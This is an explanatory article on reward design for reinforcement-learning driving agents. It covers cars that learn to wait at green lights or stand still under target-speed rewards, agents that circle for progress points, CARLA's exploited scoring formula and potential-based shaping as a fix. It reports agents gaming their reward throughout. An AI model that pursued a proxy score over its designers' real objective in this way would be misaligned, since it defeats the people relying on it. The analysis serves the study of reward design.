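# Reward design failures in driving agents trained by reinforcement learning

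## What a reward function tells a driving agent

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, receives a number after each action and gradually shifts towards actions that bring larger numbers. Researchers use it to train programs that drive cars, mostly in simulators, because a car early in training crashes frequently. The designers write a reward function, a formula that scores what happens on the road, rather than rules for when to brake or how far to steer. The agent learns to brake and steer from those scores. Reward design fails when the agent learns to score well but still drives badly. For example, it may sit at a green light or never leave its parking space.

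### One drive, step by step

Training repeats a short loop millions of times. The agent observes its own speed, the lane, nearby cars and the colour of the traffic light. It picks an action, usually a steering angle and some throttle or brake. The simulator then advances by a fraction of a second and returns a reward and a new observation. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

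Each training drive is an episode, which ends when a termination condition occurs, such as a crash or arrival, or when time runs out. The agent can earn no more reward after that.

Take an invented street, 40 metres long, with a traffic light halfway. The reward function pays 1 point per metre along the route and 20 points on arrival, and it subtracts 50 for a collision. Arrival and collision end the episode, and so does a limit of ten steps. A careful drive could go like this:

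| Step | What happens | Reward | Reward at a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The road is clear and the car drives 10 m | 10 | 10.00 |
| 2 | The light turns red and the car drives 10 m to the line | 10 | 9.00 |
| 3 | The light stays red and the car waits | 0 | 0.00 |
| 4 | The light turns green and the car drives 10 m | 10 | 7.29 |
| 5 | The car drives the last 10 m and arrives | 30 | 19.68 |
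| Total | | 60 | 45.97 |

The total is the return, the sum of rewards over a drive, and training tries to make it as large as possible. Most learning algorithms also apply a discount factor γ, a number usually just under 1 that multiplies each later step's reward once more. For a drive of T steps with rewards r₁ to r_T, the return is then

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T$$

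Traffic varies, so the same policy earns different total rewards on different days, and the agent has to maximise the average total. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) therefore defines the agent's goal as maximising the expected sum of rewards.

Real reward functions can look much like the invented one. *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) rewards distance along the route, adds 100 once the car has halted within 5 metres of its goal, and subtracts up to 20 for a collision or running a red light. The time limit is based on a minimum speed of 5 metres per second, so a 500-metre route allows 100 seconds, or 2,000 steps. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses a simpler reward, which gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 each for a collision and for leaving the road. Its discount factor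 is 0.99 and its drives last at most 91 steps, about nine seconds, so a car that reaches the goal on the last step receives a discounted reward of about 0.40 points.

The discount factor serves two purposes that are easy to confuse. It expresses a preference about time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020), a survey, associates low values with short-sighted behaviour and values near 1 with agents that pursue a distant goal. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) leave speed of arrival out of their reward because discounting already makes an early arrival worth more than a late one. Discounting also helps neural networks learn. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) treat it only as a learning aid, and leave it out when they work out which of two drives a reward function ranks higher.

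The choice of discount factor can change which drive earns the higher return. Suppose the car on the invented street runs the red light and arrives in four steps, with rewards of 10, 10, 10 and 30. Without discounting, its return is 60, the same as for the careful drive. With a discount factor of 0.9, its return is 48.97, against 45.97 for the careful drive. At that discount factor, running the light has the higher expected return as long as the chance of a crash in the junction is below about 4 per cent.

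### Proxy reward and true objective

The street's designers did not want a car that runs red lights, but the reward formula has no term for running them, perhaps because its author took stopping for granted. The true objective is what the designers want from the drive, whether or not anyone has written it down. They train the agent with a proxy reward, which stands in for that objective. Reward hacking means scoring high on the proxy while doing badly on the true objective.

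*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) tightens this definition, because a formula that was nonsense from the start would also produce terrible driving, and few people would call that hacking. It requires that the proxy correlate with the true reward over the behaviour of some baseline policy, such as ordinary careful drivers, and that training on the proxy produce a policy that does worse than the baseline by the true objective. On the invented street, distance covered correlates with good driving as long as everybody stops at red lights. But a reward for distance gives the agent no incentive to stop, and the correlation breaks when it runs the lights.

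The pattern occurs well beyond cars. A well-known example is a boat in a racing game that goes in circles to score points. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning and describes one group of them as solutions that meet the literal terms of a task without solving it as its designers intended.

Knox and colleagues object that the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" "implicitly and unfairly blame the agent" for correctly optimising a flawed function. The objection is fair and matters in practice, because someone who thinks the agent cheated will look for a better-behaved agent instead of repairing the reward function. "Reward hacking" remains in use, but it assumes that the agent did optimise its reward. That is worth checking in each case, since some cars drive badly because training never got them to optimise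 it.

### Why driving is hard to score

If a reward function ignores red lights, the obvious response is to add a term for them, then others for speeding, hard braking, and so on. Knox and colleagues list what a full account of a drive would have to include: progress towards the destination, time taken, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car, including pollution and effects on the climate. These come in different units, but the return is a single number, so somebody has to decide how much each counts against the others, such as how many minutes of delay equal one scraped bumper.

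It is also unclear who should set the weights. Passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, residents, manufacturers and regulators all have a stake, and Knox and colleagues expect the right weights to vary between regions and even between uses of the same car. They also found no research on how to measure whether one scoring formula matches these groups' interests better than another. Asking people to grade drives directly does not resolve this, as the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) reports that human evaluators gave widely differing scores. People recognise bad driving when it occurs, but they are not trained to score it or to judge whether weaving is worse than speeding.

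The timing of reward also matters, because much of a drive's value depends on whether the car arrives, which nobody knows until the end. A learner that receives its only signal after several minutes has to work out which of thousands of small actions led to it. This tempts designers to add reward shaping, meaning extra reward that guides learning but does not measure the desired outcome, such as a small reward for staying near the middle of the lane. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 published driving rewards they examined contained reward shaping. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) surveyed about 100 papers in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* and found collision penalties, speed control and deviation from the lane centre among the most common reward terms. A simulator can measure all of these at every step, which is surely part of their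 appeal.

Most of that work uses CARLA, an open-source simulator for training and testing driving software in virtual towns with traffic, weather and traffic lights. Its benchmark measure, the Driving Score, multiplies route completion (the percentage of the planned route driven) by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. A car that completes the whole route without an infraction scores 100.

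The Driving Score is also a proxy, and entrants have exploited it. When CARLA announced a new version for March 2025, it explained that they had learned to score higher by stopping partway than by trying to finish. The old formula multiplied the score by a penalty for each infraction. If each penalty is 0.6 and a car commits one infraction in each fifth of the route, stopping at 40 per cent yields 40 × 0.6² = 14.4, while finishing yields 100 × 0.6⁵ = 7.8. The new formula, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, divides route completion by 1 plus the sum of the infractions' coefficients. A collision with another vehicle has a coefficient of 0.7, so a car that hits one vehicle in each fifth of the route now scores 40 / 2.4 = 16.7 by stopping at 40 per cent and 100 / 4.5 = 22.2 by finishing.

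That repair works when infractions come at a steady rate. But a car that has driven 80 per cent of a route without an infraction, and would hit a pedestrian (coefficient 1.0) on the rest, still scores 80 by stopping and 50 by finishing, though most people would want it to stop in that case.

### Why a trained car may stand still

The entrants who stopped early had found that a stationary car can earn the highest score available, and a learning algorithm can find this too. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a simulated car that loses 100 points per collision and whose speed can never fall to zero. The designers set that minimum partly because the agent could otherwise avoid collisions by standing still. An agent rewarded for correct speed can also get a large return by waiting at a green light. In cases like these, the fault is in the reward formula,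 because the agent has done its job of seeking reward.

A car may also stand still under a reward function that favours driving. Training usually changes the policy in small steps, so it can settle in a local optimum, where no small change helps although a very different behaviour would earn more reward. Jaeger and colleagues found this with an existing reward that adds up separate terms for speed, position and orientation. They varied the size of the mini-batch, the number of recorded steps used for each policy update. Cars trained with 256 steps averaged a Driving Score of 34, by the older formula, while those trained with 1,024 averaged 2. On many routes, the cars in the second group did not drive, collecting good reward for position and orientation but giving up reward for speed. By the end of training they had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer, and a car that speeds up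 before it can steer presumably loses more reward than it gains. Both runs used the same reward function, so it cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers hypothesise that larger mini-batches smooth the learning process and make it easier to get stuck.

The agent may also never have experienced successful driving. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* describes how this happens when a collision costs points but does not end the episode. A beginner acts almost at random, and random driving hits a road edge far more often than it reaches a goal. The learning algorithm keeps a running estimate of how much reward lies ahead. Because almost all the rewards it receives are penalties, the estimate becomes pessimistic, and actions that preceded the penalties, such as accelerating harder, become less likely. The cars then freeze on the road. The paper offers this as practical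 advice, without a measured comparison, but its own reward, which gives 1 for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision, shows how it could happen. If random driving reaches the goal in 2 drives out of 100 and has one collision in 90, its average return before discounting is 0.02 − 0.9 × 0.75, or about −0.66, while a parked car gets 0. The paper's finished policy reached its goal 99.4 per cent of the time, with collisions at 0.5 per cent and road departures at 0.6, for a return of about 0.99. That is far better than parking, but a beginner has no evidence that driving can earn so much.

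Designers can compare the return of standing still with the return of a good drive under the same reward function. If standing still earns more, they need a different reward, because more training will not help and a better algorithm will only learn to stand still more reliably. If the good drive earns more, the reward function already ranks the two correctly, and the remedy may lie in training. For frozen cars, the self-play paper recommends more exploration, meaning more varied actions early on, so that some cars reach the goal by chance. For a car stuck in a local optimum of not moving, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive passably, or adding shaping openly and removing it later. They warn against making the reward itself lenient about crashes to get a beginner moving. They argue that the true reward is part of the task and should not depend on the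 current policy's skill.

In practice, agents get stuck much more easily on some reward functions than on others. Jaeger and colleagues got their cars moving by replacing the reward function. Their simpler one, which rewards only route completion, had a lower Driving Score than the old one with the small mini-batch (21 against 34), but reached 38 with the large one.

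## Paying for correct speed and position: agents that wait at green lights

Jaeger and colleagues replaced a reward that gives a car points at every step for staying close to the speed, lane position and heading that the designers' rules mark as correct. The speed part is called a target-speed reward. The rules can use all the information in the simulator, such as the state of each traffic light and the exact middle of each lane. Jaeger and colleagues compare this to imitation learning, in which a program copies an expert driver, because the "correct" values come from what is in effect a small rule-based driver.

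Designers like these rewards because they are dense, meaning they give feedback at every step. A car that brakes too late for a red light loses reward within a tenth of a second, so the learning algorithm can easily link the loss to the action that caused it. Earlier projects rewarded forward speed and ended the drive at the first infraction, which worked on roads without other traffic. Several groups reported that such simple rewards gave the agent too little feedback to learn from once other cars and pedestrians were present.

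### The formula and what it teaches

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*, introduced the version that became the usual model for later CARLA agents. Their own agent drove from a single front camera and won the camera-only track of a CARLA driving competition. Knox and colleagues, who corresponded with the team, give the reward for each step as

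$$r = \left(1 - \frac{|v_{\text{desired}} - v|}{40}\right) - 0.5\,\frac{d}{2} - 0.5\,h$$

Here v is the car's speed in km/h and d is its distance in metres from the middle of its path. The heading error h rises from 0 when the car points along its path to 1 when it points 10 degrees off on a straight road or 25 degrees off in a turn. The desired speed is 40 km/h on a clear road. It falls steadily to 0 as the car approaches a red light or an obstacle, and returns to 40 when the light turns green. A car travelling at 30 km/h on a clear road, half a metre off centre and pointing 2 degrees off its path, earns 0.75 − 0.125 − 0.1 = 0.525. The drive ends and the car loses 1 point if it hits something, runs a red light, strays more than 2 metres from its path or gets stuck for no reason.

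The researchers added the heading term late. With only the first two terms, cars weaved around the middle of the lane, because weaving earned almost as much reward as driving straight. When they removed the heading term as a test, the car's average angle to the road rose from under 0.9 degrees to 1.39 degrees.

The changing speed target has a much larger effect. Toromanoff and colleagues trained one agent with the desired speed fixed at its maximum, so it could learn to brake only from having its drives cut short. In a test town where pedestrians stepped out in front of the car, it passed 31 per cent of traffic lights without an infraction and 42 per cent of pedestrians without a collision. A comparable agent trained with the changing target passed 98 per cent of lights and 82 per cent of pedestrians.

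Discounting is probably part of the reason. With the discount factor of 0.99 and time step of 0.1 seconds that Knox and colleagues give, reward that arrives after a 30-second red light is worth about 5 per cent of its undiscounted value (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so an agent loses little by forfeiting it. A target-speed reward gives the agent immediate credit for braking, and it plainly works for this purpose.

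However, this reward also gives points to a car that stands still. The speed term never drops below zero, and a car parked straight in the middle of its lane loses nothing on the other two terms. If the desired speed is 30 km/h, the parked car earns 1 − 30/40 = 0.25 per step, or 25 points in ten seconds. Knox and colleagues also calculate 25 points, assuming that the rule against getting stuck takes effect after ten seconds. That is far less than the 1,200 points they calculate for a flawless kilometre at 30 km/h, but the parked car earns it without any risk.

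The formula also gives reward for each step, whereas passengers care about the distance covered. At half the desired speed, 15 km/h, the car receives only 0.625 points per step but takes twice as long to cover the kilometre, so it collects 1,500 points, compared with 1,200 for the correct drive. Toromanoff and colleagues avoided this problem because their training drives did not end on arrival. The car continued along a new stretch of route until something went wrong, so driving slowly gained it no extra steps, and the average reward per step was what mattered. However, a car can keep that average high without moving if it stands where the desired speed is zero.

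### Sitting through the green

Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, took over this design for an agent called Roach. Roach drives from a map-like view of the simulated town and serves as a teacher for other agents that have only a camera. Its reward per step is

$$r = 1 - \frac{|v - v_{\text{desired}}|}{6} - 0.5\,d - \theta - 0.1\,s$$

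with speeds in metres per second, d again the distance from the lane centre in metres, and θ the heading error in radians. The last term takes off 0.1 whenever the steering changes noticeably from one step to the next (s is then 1, and otherwise 0). The final step of a failed drive costs a further point, plus the car's speed if it hit something or ran a red light or stop sign. The desired speed is 6 m/s, about 22 km/h, unless a hazard detector finds a vehicle, a pedestrian, a stop sign or a red light ahead.

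| Situation | Speed term | Other terms | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving at 6 m/s on a clear road, centred and straight | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Standing at a red light | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Standing at a green light with a clear road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Driving at 3 m/s, 1 m off centre, 0.2 radians off, still correcting the steering | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 |

A car waiting at a red light earns the same reward as one driving perfectly, and it cannot run into anything. When Jaeger and colleagues trained agents with this reward function, some of them learned to stay at the line when the light turned green. CARLA's lights have long red phases and short green ones, so a car that stays put loses its speed reward only briefly, until the light turns red again. One model was stopped at a green light after about 2 million recorded steps.

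In many of the training runs, the agents later stopped waiting at green lights, but they still approached them slowly when training ended. In Jaeger and colleagues' example, the car slows from 4 m/s to 3 m/s as it nears the light, then speeds up to 5 m/s after passing it. If nothing else was in the way, slowing to 3 m/s cut its speed reward from about 0.67 to 0.5 per step. The researchers presume that the car was trying to reach the light when it next turned red.

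That reading is plausible, though the same slowing could have other causes. A green light may change just as the car arrives, and running a red ends the drive. The test routes also include other cars that run red lights, so some caution at a junction makes sense. Training a second agent with no speed reward at red lights would help separate these explanations. The researchers do not report in how many runs the agent waited or for how long, so we know that the behaviour occurs but not how common it is.

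Zhang and colleagues did not report this problem in 2021. In their tests, Roach completed at least 95 per cent of its routes. It got blocked about once every 7 to 11 kilometres on the harder of their two benchmarks and never on the easier one. But only long standstills count as blockages, so the figures would not include a car that waited through one short green light or approached it too slowly.

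### What waiting is worth

An illustration with invented timings shows why waiting tempts a learner. Suppose a light is red for 50 seconds and green for 10. A car that never moves earns 1 per step during the red and, using the 0.25 from the parked-car example, a little during the green as well. Its average is

$$\frac{50 \times 1 + 10 \times 0.25}{60} = 0.875$$

Flawless driving earns 1 per step, so the formula ranks driving above waiting, but only by an eighth. The light timings used here slightly favor waiting. Toromanoff and colleagues put CARLA's lights at green for a quarter of the time, which would lower the average reward for waiting to 0.81.

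A learner is not a flawless driver, and a crash ends the drive and all further reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, endless flawless driving is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points, and endless waiting is worth 87.5 on average. If a driving car has a probability p of crashing at each step, and earns 1 per step until then, its expected return is

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.99\,(1 - p)}$$

This equals 87.5 when p is about 0.00144, or one crash in 693 steps. At ten steps a second, driving earns more reward than waiting only if the car crashes less than about once every 69 seconds. An agent early in training crashes far more often than that.

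The 69 seconds is an average over the light's whole cycle, and the answer depends heavily on when the car has to choose. Just after the light turns green, the next red is ten seconds away, so discounting reduces the value of the reward for waiting through it. Near the end of the green, 50 seconds of safe reward are about to begin. The table compares driving on permanently with waiting permanently. Its last column uses Roach's own formula, which gives no reward to a car standing at a green light.

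| When the car chooses | Driving wins if crashes are rarer than one in ... (0.25 per step at green) | The same with 0 per step at green |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the cycle | 69 s | 50 s |
| As the light turns green | 11 s | 6 s |
| One second before it turns red | 123 s | 90 s |

These figures fit what Jaeger and colleagues saw. Early in training, an agent that crashes every few seconds earns more reward by staying at the line, even when the light has only just turned green. As its driving improves, it passes the lower thresholds first and starts to leave promptly when the light changes, but staying still earns more near the end of the green. At that stage, an agent that cannot tell how long a light has been green has some reason to approach slowly.

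Roach's training ended any drive in which the car stayed below 0.1 m/s for 90 seconds. This rule barely changes the total discounted reward, because at a discount factor of 0.99 a reward 90 seconds away counts for about a ten-thousandth of its undiscounted value.

The reward function ranked good driving first, but the waiting cars did not yet drive well enough to benefit from it. The reward design was partly to blame, along with the training. The designers gave reward at the full rate for standing at a red light, so good driving earned only slightly more than waiting, and an ordinary beginner's crash rate was enough to cancel the difference.

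### Cars that stay put on an open road

The second failure with the Roach reward, in which the Driving Score fell from 34 to 2 with larger mini-batches, did not depend on traffic lights. The stationary cars were avoiding a penalty for position and heading, because those two terms are at most zero in Roach's formula.

The first table above shows how a learner could get stuck standing still. A car standing on a clear road earns 0 per step. If it creeps forward at 3 m/s before it can steer, it soon drifts off centre, and at one metre off it loses 0.3 per step. If it drifts 3.5 metres, the drive ends with a further loss of 1 point. To do better than standing still, the car has to learn to accelerate and steer together, and a small change to only one lowers its reward.

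It is less clear why a larger mini-batch should make this worse. Jaeger and colleagues suspect a smoothing effect, which would work by reducing noise in the updates. Each update moves the policy in a direction averaged over the steps in the mini-batch. When the average covers few steps, the direction is noisy, and this noise may occasionally push the policy out of a local optimum. This remains a hypothesis, because their experiment does not isolate the effect of the noise.

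Too few policy updates might also explain the result. The researchers enlarged the mini-batch by collecting four times as many driving steps before each round of updates, but kept the number of updates per round the same. If the total amount of driving was also the same, the policy received only a quarter as many updates, and cars that had started to accelerate but could not yet steer might have needed more. Fewer updates alone cannot explain the result, however, since agents trained on the simpler replacement reward improved under the same change.

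Both runs also lacked a training aid that Zhang and colleagues built into the original Roach. When a drive ended because the car was blocked, the learning algorithm nudged the policy towards the throttle in the situations of the last 100 steps. After a collision or a red-light violation, it nudged the policy towards the brake. These nudges are separate from the reward and don't change how it ranks drives. Jaeger and colleagues used settings from work on Atari games, which left out the nudges but otherwise performed better with the small mini-batch. The fall from 34 to 2 was therefore measured with the Roach reward under a different training setup, and it might have been smaller or larger under the original one.

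The same group ran into the problem again with a different set of reward terms. For nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic, they trained one agent on a reward that adds up route completion, distance from an imminent collision, obedience to the speed limit and comfort, weighted 5:5:4:2. A parked car scores perfectly on the last three terms, which make up 11 of the 16 parts.

In nuPlan the agent learned to drive anyway. Each drive starts with the car already moving at the recorded human driver's speed, and a car that stops may be hit by replayed traffic that does not react to it. In preliminary experiments in CARLA, where neither condition helps, the same kind of reward gave worse driving, and Jaeger and colleagues advise against it for general use. An additive reward that works in one simulator may succeed there because of how the drives start.

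### When the rules are wrong

The rules that set the target speed can also be wrong, and then even a perfect learner drives badly. Zhang and colleagues report that on multi-lane roads, Roach slowed down for vehicles in neighbouring lanes because the hazard detector had treated them as obstacles during training. Roach also tended to collide after right turns, because the detector covered a sector of only about 40 degrees and missed vehicles and pedestrians to the car's right. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a better detector, or replacing the rule-based detection with a less artificial reward.

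Jaeger and colleagues conclude more generally that such rewards limit performance, because they treat the rules' decisions as optimal. A car loses reward if it takes a safer or quicker way through a junction than the rules allow for. This drawback of dense feedback grows as agents improve. A crude rule about braking is far better than no guidance for a beginner, as the experiment with the fixed speed target showed, but it is mostly a source of error for an agent that already drives well.

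Some designers have kept the speed target and tried to make waiting less attractive. Think2Drive, a CARLA agent from 2024, adds a reward for distance travelled. In Jaeger and colleagues' rebuilt version, a car moving at the target speed under a 30 km/h limit would earn about 1 point per step for speed and another 0.67 for distance, while a car at a red light would still earn 1. The distance reward makes driving's advantage over waiting several times larger. It is unknown whether this prevents waiting, because the rebuilt agent averaged a Driving Score of only 7 and clearly had other problems.

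Another approach is to penalize idling. *D'BEAST* (2026) describes a CARLA agent that gains 1 point per metre of progress, loses 0.1 at each decision and loses a further 0.4 when it stands still unnecessarily. It makes five decisions a second, so it loses 25 points for ten seconds of needless waiting, as many as the parked car gained under the formula of Toromanoff and colleagues. Someone still has to write the rule for when a stop is unnecessary, which is fairly easy on this agent's training route, a 232-metre loop with one parked vehicle and one pedestrian. In dense traffic the rule would face the same difficulties as Roach's hazard detector, and a car would be penalized for stopping for a pedestrian the rule had missed.

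## Paying for progress: agents that circle, and rewards that can be collected only once

A reward for progress gives a car a stronger incentive to move off at a green light than a target-speed reward does. But it fails in another way if it adds points for approaching the goal and subtracts none for retreating.

Suppose a car earns 1 point for every metre it gets closer to its goal, measured in a straight line, and loses nothing when it moves away. It drives in a circle 10 metres across, with the goal outside the circle. The near side of the circle is 10 metres closer to the goal than the far side, so the car gains 10 points on one half of each lap and loses nothing on the other. A car that starts 1,000 metres away can earn 1,000 points by arriving, which ends the episode. It can earn the same amount by circling for 100 laps, or about 3.1 kilometres, and can then earn more by continuing to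 circle.

Discounting limits how much an agent can gain by circling, but doesn't remove the incentive. At 5 metres per second, with ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, endless circling right beside the goal is worth about 13 points. Unless the reward for arriving is larger than that, the car does better by driving nearly all the way to the goal and then circling.

### The bicycle and the boat

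Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Klassen (2016) quotes their account of the failure in a set of seminar slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. At first, the agent gained reward whenever it rode closer to the goal and lost none when it rode away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Each lap brings it 40 to 100 metres closer to a goal outside the circle, then takes it the same distance back. The circles were presumably wide because a bicycle that turns sharply tends to fall over.

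A reward for balance can also make a bicycle circle. In lecture slides, Brown University (2024) warns that points for staying upright may add up to more than the reward for arriving. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may then be to ride in circles.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to circle for points instead of finishing a boat race. In the game, CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course and get no direct reward for progress around it. OpenAI had included the game in a set of tests for racing agents because it assumed the score would reflect how well an agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish the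 race, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

The game's scoring presumably worked well enough for people, who understood that they were supposed to finish, but the agent had only the score. Both the boat and the bicycle could collect the same reward repeatedly, the boat by waiting for targets to reappear and the bicycle by undoing its progress.

Knox and colleagues describe circling as a common loophole in reinforcement learning generally, but they found no catastrophic case in the driving papers they reviewed. They suggest that designers who tune a reward by trial and error notice such behaviour and remove it before publication. They did find a milder loophole, in which a racing agent kept to the middle of the track because its reward favoured the middle, and so missed the best racing line. Parking may be more prone to circling. *Optimal Reward Shaping* (2026) attributes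 cars spinning in circles, near or far from the parking space, to rewards that simply add up distance, heading error and collision penalties. It argues that these rewards penalise a distant car for its heading before the heading matters.

### Charging for retreat

The obvious fix is to subtract as much reward for each metre of retreat as the car gains for each metre of approach. *SceneFactory* (2026), a driving simulator, does this along the planned route and adds a small penalty for idling. It counts at most 2 metres of progress per step in either direction. This cap could let a car gain net reward by retreating more than 2 metres in a step and returning in smaller steps, but at 30 steps a second it only applies above 60 metres per second.

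The simulator measures progress along the route, which also matters because the training route in *D'BEAST* is a loop. The straight-line distance to the finish first grows and then shrinks, so measuring progress by that distance would penalise the car for driving the first half correctly.

Klassen shows the effect of subtracting points for moves away from the goal in a small example without discounting. A bicycle stands on a line of positions leading to a goal. Each move loses 1 point, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each move toward the goal.

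| Move | Original reward | 3 points added for approach only | 3 points also subtracted for retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position towards the goal | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One position away from it | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| There and back | −2 | +1 | −2 |

If the bicycle gets a 3-point bonus for moving toward its destination but no penalty for moving away, it gains a net point each time it rolls forward and back, so it can keep gaining points without ever arriving. If it also loses 3 points for moving away, each round trip loses it 2 points overall, the same as without the bonus.

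Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in the paper that Klassen's slides present, turned this into a general rule called potential-based shaping. The designer assigns every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher in more promising situations. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor used in the return. Over a drive of N steps, from s₀ to s_N, the extra rewards add up to

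$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\,\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every situation between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Without discounting (γ = 1), a lap that ends where it began has Φ(s_N) = Φ(s₀), so the potential terms sum to zero.

With discounting, a single lap may still add something, but the total added over an endless drive depends only on where the car started. As N grows, γ^N shrinks to zero, and if the potentials are bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains. From a given start, every policy's return shifts by this same amount, so the best policy stays the best and a nearly best one stays nearly best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other kind of extra reward can change the best policy unless the designers know more about the environment.

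Few designers of driving rewards have used this result. Knox and colleagues examined eight papers with shaped rewards in detail. None identified which part of the reward was shaping and which measured the true objective, and none discussed whether the shaping was safe in this sense.

### A parked car that receives 10 points a step

The rule can produce rewards that look wrong. Take Φ as minus the distance to the goal in metres, with 1,000 metres to go and γ = 0.99. A parked car's distance doesn't change, so at each step it receives

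$$0.99 \times (-1000) - (-1000) = +10$$

This reward for doing nothing does not repeat the bicycle's mistake, because the car earns no more from it than from driving to the goal. The discounted total of 10 points a step for ever is 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000. A car that drives to the goal, where the potential is 0, also receives a discounted total of 0 − (−1,000) = 1,000, however long it takes.

| | Extra reward with 1,000 m to go | Extra reward with 500 m to go | Sum without discounting | Discounted total |
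|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car driving 1 m per step | 10.99 | 5.99 | 5,995 | 1,000 |
| Parked car | 10.00 | (never gets there) | grows by 10 a step | 1,000 |

The driving car earns more at first, but its extra reward falls as it gets closer, and the two effects cancel exactly. Therefore, only the original reward determines how the two cars rank.

If a designer adds up the rewards without discounting, the parked car's total passes the driving car's after about 200 steps, or 20 seconds at ten steps a second. Parking can also earn more with discounting if the discount factor in the shaping formula differs from the one used in training. For example, if somebody raises the training value to 0.999 to make the agent more patient but leaves 0.99 in the formula, the parked car's total rises to 10,000 and the driving car's to only about 4,300. A modest reward for arriving would then be too small to make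 driving the better choice.

Even when the two match, the guarantee covers only the ranking, so shaping doesn't strengthen a weak objective. If the original reward is 100 points on arrival and the drive takes 1,000 steps, discounting reduces those points to about 0.004, so arriving is worth barely more than parking, with or without shaping.

Shaping mainly helps at the beginning of training. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning algorithms, it has the same effect as giving the agent better starting estimates of future reward. A useful potential is thus a rough guess at the future reward from each situation. Ng, Harada and Russell tested this on a grid where the agent lost 1 point per move and went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time, and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated the points the agent would lose on the way to the goal by dividing the number of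 moves to the goal by 0.8. They report that such potentials can shorten learning substantially.

### What a finite episode leaves behind

The argument about endless drives relies on γ^N shrinking to zero. But training drives end, often after a few hundred steps, which leaves the term γ^N Φ(s_N). That term depends on where the drive ended, which the agent can influence.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second. With shaping, an agent starting from a potential of 0 receives 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, where γ is the discount factor. The first therefore gives the larger reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and practically every driving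 agent uses a much higher value.

Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whatever situation a drive ends, even when it ends because time runs out. The same situation keeps its normal potential in drives that pass through it. In the example with 1,000 metres to go, the extra rewards then total 1,000 whether the car arrives, crashes or is still parked at the time limit.

An ordinary progress reward gives 1 point per metre along the route and subtracts 1 point per metre of retreat. This is potential-based shaping without discounting, with distance covered as the potential. A car that crashes after 500 metres keeps 500 points. Grześ's repair would subtract all 500 at the last step, so progress would have no influence on which policy is best.

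So designers have to decide whether progress is only a hint or part of what they want. If it is only a hint, the reward function should subtract the progress points at the end of the drive, and a separate reward must be given for arriving. If the agent keeps the points, progress becomes part of the objective, and designers have to accept how it ranks unfinished drives.

### CaRL: one hundred points and no more

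Jaeger and colleagues chose to let the agent keep them. Their reward for each step is

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

RC_t is the percentage of the route that the car completes during the step. Each p_t is a penalty factor between 0 and 1 for a lesser fault such as speeding, and equals 1 when the car is not committing it. A serious infraction, such as a collision, ends the drive. T is a further penalty on the final step. It is 1 point for a collision or a red-light violation and 0 otherwise.

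A 1,000-metre route offers 100 points in total, so a car that covers 1 metre in a step earns 0.1 points. If it is speeding and the speeding factor is, say, 0.5, it earns 0.05 and can't go back to earn the other half. A car that stands still earns 0, whether the light is red or green. Waiting therefore only delays the remaining reward, which removes the incentive that led some agents to sit through green lights.

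Multiplying also helps a beginner. Under the Roach reward, a car that crept forward before it could steer lost points at every step for being off centre. Under CaRL's formula, clumsy progress earns less than clean progress but never less than standing still, until a serious infraction ends the drive. Jaeger and colleagues add two conditions. Factors for faults that a beginner cannot avoid, such as uncomfortable driving, must stay above 0, or the beginner would receive no reward. The penalty T must also be small, so that a beginner doesn't lose more reward than it gains by trying to drive. With T = 1, a car on a 1,000-metre route recovers the penalty after 10 metres of clean driving.

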